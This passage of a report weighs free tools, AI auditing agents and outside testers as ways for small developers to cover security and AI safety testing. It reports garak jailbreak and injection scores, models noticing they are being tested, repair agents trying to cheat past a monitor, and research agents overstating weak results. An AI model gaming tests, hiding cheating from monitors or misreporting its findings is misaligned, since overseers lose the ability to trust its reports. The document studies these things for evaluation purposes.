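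Many alerts therefore go unanswered. GitHub, where many developers keep their code, has a free service called Dependabot that alerts them to vulnerable libraries. According to the company's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), developers resolved close to 20% of the alerts within a day and about 30% within a month. Teams may have had good reason to ignore some of the rest, since many alerts are false. But *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites a study of 356,283 packages on npm, the main collection of JavaScript libraries, which found that the latest releases of 20% of them still had flaws from the libraries that their own libraries used, more than a year after a fix had come out.

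*Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025) proposes using an AI model to filter Dependabot's alerts, so that developers see only those the model judges relevant to their project. The idea is sensible, but a proposal is not evidence that the filter works. Developers would have to trust the model as well as Dependabot, and wrongly dismissing one real flaw does more damage than letting through ten false alarms.

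### Fixes that arrive ready to install

Dependabot can also prepare the repair. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) describes two ways it does this. For security updates, it finds projects with a vulnerable library and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the developer can accept with a click. For version updates, it proposes the newest release of every library at regular intervals, whether or not the old one has a known flaw.

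An earlier study that the paper cites found that developers accepted 65.42% of the security pull requests, most of them within a day. By comparison, only 30% of alerts were resolved within a month. The two figures come from different samples, and developers who ask for pull requests may be more careful than others, so the ready-made fix may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is large and matches what the interviewed developers had asked for.

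Accepting an update can also break the software. A developer in the same paper preferred to handle updates by hand after several had broken things. The shop's three programmers need a way to catch this, such as automatic checks that run before they accept a change. That requires knowing their product, but not much about security.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on speed. It followed 832 flaws in Java libraries from when the library's maintainers fixed them to when other projects installed the fix. For about 82% of the flaws, the fixed version was out before the flaw appeared in the US government's public database. In those cases, a team that updated promptly would have had the fix before the flaw was listed.

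Of the 1,677 observed installations of fixes, 85.3% came after the listing. Projects with Dependabot's version updates switched on installed fixes a median of 10.4 days after release, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Dependabot may not have caused the difference, since teams that set up automatic updates may be more diligent anyway. The comparison also leaves out projects that never installed a fix.

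The study suggests that most teams fixed flaws by installing new library versions as routine maintenance, without thinking about security. Only 7.0% of the sampled discussions and pull requests behind these updates mentioned the flaw. An ordinary developer could fix a flaw this way because the library's maintainers had already understood it, written the repair and published it.

The same data show how much the default setting matters. Dependabot was free and 78.2% of the projects used it at some point, but version updates, the setting associated with the fastest fixes, were on for only 8.5% of the observed installations. A project gets version updates only after someone adds a configuration file.

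### Let's Encrypt and CISA

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in late 2015, went further and automated a whole task. It issues free certificates, the small files a website needs so that a visitor's browser can encrypt the connection and confirm that it has reached the right address. Site owners used to buy certificates, install them by hand and remember to renew them. With Let's Encrypt, a program on the website's server requests the certificate and proves that it controls the address, for instance by placing a specified code at a specified location on the site. The program can then install the certificate and renew it before it expires.

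The service became one of the largest issuers of certificates on the web within a few years, and encrypted connections went from a minority of page visits to a large majority. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because browsers started warning people about unencrypted sites and hosting companies made encryption easier. But many owners of small sites now have a working certificate without learning what one is.

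This worked because the task has a right answer that software can check, namely whether the program controls the address. The certificate also does only one thing, so a fraudster can get one for a fake bank, and the shop with the faulty coupons is just as easy to rob after getting one.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers organisations free scans of their internet-facing systems. It runs the scans from outside and sends regular reports of what it finds. A small town's government that signs up doesn't have to install, update or configure anything, which removes part of the burden that Nather described, but it still has to fix the problems CISA reports.

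It is harder to say how much the scanning achieves. If enrolled organisations have fewer flaws after a year, one reason may be that organisations willing to sign up are also willing to fix things. A fair test would compare them with similar organisations that did not sign up or were still waiting for a place. Small organisations can also have trouble finding the help. Herr and colleagues noted in 2022 that federal support for smaller organisations was spread over many agencies, and wanted CISA to combine it in one programme. They also wanted large technology vendors to provide the most secure version of their products by default, at no extra cost for small firms, so that fewer of them would need to look for help.

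### Five garak scores for one model

*garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the language model scanner's own introductory page, compares it to nmap and Metasploit, which are standard tools for examining and attacking computer networks. Both are mainly for people who know how such attacks work, so the comparison gives small developers a reason to be cautious.

The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, collects garak results in the way that older databases collect software flaws. AVID (2026) gives Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a later version of the Kimi K2 model, a score of 33.3 on one garak test, and AVID gives it 0.0 on another. Both results date from February 2026. These are the two records alongside three others for the same model, with confidence intervals calculated from the counts:

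| garak test | AVID record | Passed | Score | 95% interval for the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HijackKillHumans (injected instructions aimed at harming people) | AVID-2026-R0199 | 227 of 256 | 88.7 | 84–92% |
| AutoDANCached (stored jailbreak prompts) | AVID-2026-R0132 | 3 of 3 | 100.0 | 29–100% |
| TAPCached (stored jailbreak prompts) | AVID-2026-R0204 | 3 of 9 | 33.3 | 7–70% |
| StringAssemblyDataExfil (leaking data through web content) | AVID-2026-R0212 | 0 of 2 | 0.0 | 0–84% |
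| ThreatenJSON (threats in a request for JSON, a data format) | AVID-2026-R0155 | 0 of 1 | 0.0 | 0–98% |

Only the first of these scores gives much information about how often the model fails. The perfect score comes from three attempts, and a model that fails more than half the time could still pass three in a row. The zero for ThreatenJSON comes from a single attempt, and a model that withstands that prompt 19 times in 20 would still have a one-in-20 chance of scoring zero.

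Even one failure shows that an attack can work, but the developer also has to know whether the failure matters. The ThreatenJSON record describes a weakness to "JSON-based threat prompts" but does not explain what harm could follow. A specialist might dismiss it in a minute, while a newcomer who sees a red zero might spend a week on it or learn to ignore such results.

The records are inconsistent about whether a high score is good. A sentence in each record describes garak as counting failures, but the column of numbers is headed "Passed". High scores are presumably good, since 100 is blue, 88.7 is green and zero is red, and the table above assumes so. Someone who relied on that sentence instead would read the 33.3 as three failures in nine and think that the model had resisted most of the attacks. The detector that decides each pass can also be wrong, like any other grader.

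The records list Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, as the deployer. A developer that runs the same weights on its own machines with different settings might get different results, so it would have to repeat the tests.

### Where AI models differ from ordinary software

A software flaw database is useful to non-specialists because everyone who has version 2.3 of a library has the same faulty code. AVID can offer less certainty. Its *Database* page distinguishes a report, which records one occurrence with evidence, from a vulnerability, which is a failure that recurs. The project added 277 reports in its 2026 relaunch but has stopped adding vulnerabilities for now. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the field has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

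The database can still save a developer work. A team that adapts Kimi K2 can see which attacks succeeded against the original and try those first. It can't skip these tests, because further training may have removed the weaknesses or made them worse.

The difference in repairs is greater. When a Java library has a flaw, the maintainers fix it once, and every project that uses the library can install the new version. But Hasan and colleagues found that 17.9% of the flaws had no fixed version when they became public, and some projects had to wait more than four months for one. The AVID records for Kimi K2 list no fixed version. The team that adapted the model would have to repair it itself, for instance by moving to a newer model and redoing its adaptations, and then check that reworded versions of the attack no longer work.

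An update system like Dependabot's would also reach only honest users of an open-weight model. Most people who use a Java library want its flaws fixed, but a criminal who has downloaded a model that helps with fraud doesn't want a safer version.

A missed flaw in the online shop mainly hurts the shop and its customers. The harm can spread, as Herr and colleagues show with a case in which attackers breached a small heating and air-conditioning contractor and through it reached the card details of millions of customers of the US retailer Target. But the shop can repair the flaw as soon as someone notices it. A developer cannot repair weights it has already published, so it needs a test that rarely misses problems, and missing problems is where the scanners' record is weakest.

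False alarms are also a bigger problem for model developers. A small software team can install every update Dependabot proposes, including fixes to code it never uses, and lose little time, so the tool can be worth using despite its many irrelevant warnings. A model developer cannot retrain or postpone a release each time a scanner reports a failure, so it has to decide which failures are serious, and free scanners have never been good at judging that.

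Ordinary software is also more consistent than a model. The payment library contains its flaw on every run, and the scanner only has to read the version number, whereas a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Repeated attempts are easy to automate, and a tool could withhold scores based on a single attempt. Attackers change their methods, so someone has to keep updating a list of known jailbreaks, just as with a list of known software flaws.

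Some AI safety tasks resemble the ones that free security tools took over, such as keeping test agents off the internet by default. A company that hosts its own model could also use a filter that receives new jailbreak patterns automatically, much as projects receive Dependabot's updates. Both would work for a team that knows nothing about the attacks. But nobody could write a default that decides whether a tutoring chatbot is too familiar with a lonely child, because the answer depends on the product, as it did with the shop's coupons.

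## Getting the missing skills from AI agents or outside testers

When no default setting is suitable, as with the tutoring chatbot, a language model can still assess the conversation. The newest argument for doing without safety staff is that AI agents can plan a test, run it and judge the result. The older alternative to in-house staff is to hire outside testers.

### How Petri and Bloom conduct an audit

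Petri already works this way. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the process, which would go as follows for the tutoring service:

1. Staff decide what to look for. They suspect that the chatbot encourages children to depend on it.
2. They write a seed instruction, a brief in plain language for the auditor model. It might ask the auditor to play a twelve-year-old with no friends who finishes her homework and keeps wanting to talk.
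3. The auditor writes the chatbot's background instructions, plays the child and invents the results of any tools the chatbot uses. If the chatbot responds well, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else.
4. The judge model quotes the passages that matter, then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on each of 36 default qualities. Staff can add their own, such as encouraging dependence.
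5. Staff read the worst conversations, check whether the judge was right and rewrite the brief.

Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs, whereas Petri is for exploring. Bloom writes its own scenarios, starting by having a model work out how the user's chosen behaviour might appear. After the conversations, another model summarises the scores in a report.

### How Anthropic's researchers checked the results

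Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested the tool Bloom by instructing copies of Claude to behave in ten unusual ways, such as flattering users or growing steadily more cheerful. They hid those instructions from the models running and judging the test. Bloom scored the altered copies clearly higher than ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

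This is good evidence that Bloom can confirm a suspicion. It is weaker evidence that Bloom can find unsuspected faults, because the researchers gave Bloom the same description they had used to create each fault.

They also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation between their scores and Claude Opus 4.1's was 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. They had already used these models' mistakes to refine the judge's instructions. Some of the large disagreements came from highly technical transcripts, which a non-specialist would also find hardest to check.

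The choice of auditor or judge model can change the result. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the planted cheerfulness raised the score by about one point, compared with about six for other models. As a judge in Petri, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did. Anthropic therefore used five models as both auditor and judge and averaged the scores, which a free tool could do by default.

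Another problem is that models recognise artificial scenarios. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, these changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But they also made the scenarios' temptations less obvious, so some models missed the temptations and scored as better behaved. The researchers found this by reading transcripts. According to Anthropic, Petri's third version has an add-on that tests a model inside its real scaffold, with its real background instructions.

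Anthropic warned in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and that Petri "is not a substitute for careful human review". Models have improved since, but in January 2026, when Anthropic's researchers worked on seed instructions, they still spent most of that time thinking up behaviours and scenarios.

### Agents that repair faults

A developer also has to fix the faults it finds. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to automate the fixes for ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

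For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour and got back a score on three to five public benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the retraining had closed. The evaluation disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. The researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check that the repair was real.

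For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The team compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method outperformed the researchers' ideas on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods from six people. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

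An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus processor time. The team paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so one person costs $1,200 for eight hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

This is strong evidence that agents can replace some specialist work, and Anthropic has released the system for others to use. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier free agent that also reduced safety failures with little human help. But people chose the ten faults and validated the benchmarks. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the repair did not carry over to other tests, so a developer that picked a single test might get a model that passes only that test.

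### Agents with no score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, research questions that no benchmark could settle. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in model fees, processors and web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work, acting as conference reviewers.

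The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. A safety test could fail in the same way if an agent tried a few easy scenarios, found no misbehaviour and reported that the model was safe. Both agents also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much was left.

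The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. This is mildly encouraging for a developer without specialists, who can use an AI critic to identify an unreliable report even if the agent that wrote it cannot fix it.

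Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. But the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Unlike a small developer's safety test, a conference paper also has to be original. The team plans to test newer models.

### Language models as a panel of experts

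Developers also need experts to estimate how much harm a given test score implies. SaferAI used language models to make these estimates, and Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. They formed panels from five copies of a language model, assigned to different roles such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The copies made estimates, were shown each other's reasons and revised their estimates, as SaferAI's human experts had. This procedure, the Delphi method, normally takes a human panel three to four months.

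The researchers first asked the panels to predict how well AI agents had done on three hacking benchmarks, given other agents' results. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions correlated with the true scores at between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. The accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were using what they already knew about those agents and benchmarks.

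Unlike those scores, the chance that a real criminal succeeds can't be measured. Lorenz and Fritz instead compared the panels with human experts whom SaferAI researchers had asked how likely an attacker with AI help would be to develop working malware. Two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. On that question, a language model seems about as good a guide as a second human panel.

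The models agreed less with people on open-ended counts, such as how many attempts each attacker would make. In the invented fraud example, extra attempts added more to the losses than better emails did, so an error in the number of attempts could matter more than an error in the probabilities.

In a ransomware study, the briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average amount they pay ($550,000). The question was about the amount, but four of the five panellists in each AI panel started from the two figures multiplied together, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz read the panellists' reasoning and traced the gap between the AI and human estimates to the question's ambiguous wording. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. This mistake is especially relevant to a small team, because a developer with no human panel would not have seen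 the gap.

### Who checks the agent

Checking an AI agent's work can take much less skill than doing it. If an agent claims to have broken into a practice computer, anyone can check whether it retrieved the string hidden there. If it claims to have repaired a model, testing the model on a benchmark the agent never saw can confirm this. But if the agent reports that it found nothing, the checker has to know what it should have tried.

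In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, because much of the work has no clear test of success. They are mainly concerned about far more powerful future systems, but the argument also applies to a founder today who receives a well-written audit report and cannot tell what is missing.

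A second AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from the repair agents, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Because the monitor and the agents were the same model, they may share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models might not reveal it.

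A team without specialists can test an auditing agent with planted faults, as Bloom did. It could instruct copies of its model to misbehave in ten different ways, mix their transcripts with ordinary ones and count how many the agent catches. Even if the agent catches all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and real faults are probably subtler than planted ones. The exercise would still expose a useless agent in an afternoon. It can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to plant, so whoever runs it needs some knowledge of the subject, though not the skill to build the evaluation.

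### What outside testers need

Outside testers can supply that knowledge if the developer gives them enough to work with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide this into access to the model, information about it and time. They propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suitable for |
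|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, possibly with refusals removed | Basic facts, such as the model's background instructions and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and fine-tune the model | Details such as test methods, sample sizes and the share of training data with dangerous uses | Large jumps in ability |
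| AL3 | See and change the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports, red-team transcripts and a detailed account of the training data | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Time is often the scarcest of the three. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

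Leading companies hesitate to give testers deep access partly because testers could leak their secrets. Leaks are a much smaller risk for an open-weight developer, which is about to publish the weights anyway and can give them to testers early. Deep access is also more useful to such a developer, because testers who can fine-tune a model can find out what other people could turn it into.

Information is harder for a small developer to provide. A company that adapted someone else's model may not know what was in the original training data, and one with no testing staff has few internal reports to share. The developer also has to stop changing the model during testing, or the results will apply to a different version from the one it releases.

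### What outside testing costs

Two testers working eight hours a day for 20 business days would put in 320 hours. At the $150 an hour in the repair study, they would cost roughly $48,000, before computing costs and the testing firm's overheads. This is more than the $30,472 that the hypothetical five-person company would spend on its whole first year of testing with free tools. The true price could be much higher, since experts on human Delphi panels may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

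At the same rate, a full-time specialist working 1,800 hours a year would cost $270,000, the same as five or six outside tests. A company with one or two major releases a year should therefore probably use outside testers, while one with six or more would do better to hire a specialist, who could also work on problems between releases.

Some help is free, such as Mozilla's assessments and the government tests of Kimi K3, but a small company can't count on an institute choosing to test its model.

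The developer still has to know what to buy. If it asks only whether its model is "safe", it may get a general report that misses the main danger. Before signing a contract, it can ask a testing firm some questions that take little expertise:

- Which harm will you test for, and who would cause it?
- Will you remove the model's refusals first?
- How many tokens will each run get, and will you check whether the score is still rising at the limit?
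- Who will read the transcripts, and how many?
- What result would make you advise against release?

A developer may not be able to judge every answer a firm gives, but it can notice when the firm can't answer. It could also have a second expert review the answers for an hour or two, which costs much less than a second test.

### What the EU's Code of Practice expects

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, so it doesn't apply to most small developers. It is still useful to them as a view of the skills that serious testing requires.

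The Code expects evaluation teams to combine skill in testing models with knowledge of the specific danger. Its examples of suitable backgrounds include a relevant doctorate and several years of work in the field. It also expects companies to use qualified outside evaluators alongside their own teams, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched properly and found nobody. Smaller firms can ask the EU's AI Office for support.

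According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and calls for adequate staffing. It also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. They believe their three levels of access match the Code's three descriptions of appropriate access: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

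By this standard, a free framework supplies part of the testing skill and, through its ready-made tests, a little knowledge of the danger. A small developer might reasonably object that the Code's standard is meant for models far more capable than the developer's own, but a team that builds hacking tools on a modest model would still need someone who understands hacking.

### A proposed division of labour

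The following proposal is based on reasoning, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes a small developer that uses free tools and AI agents for routine work.

| Work | No specialist | One specialist | Five specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Staff list harms to their own users, and an outside expert adds what they missed | The specialist writes the threat models and consults experts on unfamiliar dangers | Two subject experts write them |
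| Running tests | Engineers run question-and-answer tests and Petri, but no agents with internet access | The specialist adds agent tests in a closed sandbox | An engineer runs larger agent tests and monitors them live |
| Elicitation | Engineers use high token limits and compare the model with an older one that experts have studied | The specialist improves prompts and scaffolds for the main danger | A dedicated person does this for every major danger |
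| Reading results | AI agents sort the transcripts, and staff check the subjects they know | The specialist checks the agents' judgements on a sample | One person checks graders and statistics, and a subject expert reads the hardest cases |
| Outside testers | Test any danger that staff can't judge, before an irreversible release | Test dangers outside the specialist's field and recheck a sample of the specialist's work | Provide independence and rare expertise, such as in biological weapons |

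A company with no specialist should release only what it can check. A hosted tutoring chatbot is a reasonable project for such a team, because the staff understand the children and can change the model later. The team should not publish the weights of a model close to the frontier unless outsiders have tested it.

The first hire should usually be a generalist who has designed and run evaluations. Subject experts can come in for a few days at a time, but every release requires someone to choose tests, improve the elicitation and question the results. If a model has one dominant danger, as a model trained for security work might, the company might do better to hire an expert in that danger and teach them to use the tools. Either way, a lone hire has nobody in the company to catch their mistakes, so an outsider should recheck part of the work.

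A team of two subject experts, an engineer, an elicitation specialist and someone who checks the graders can cover most of the skills in the table. At $270,000 per person, the team would cost $1.35 million a year, which only a company with substantial funding or an unusually dangerous product could justify. The person who checks the graders should also present the results to whoever can stop a release, and should not report to the head of product.
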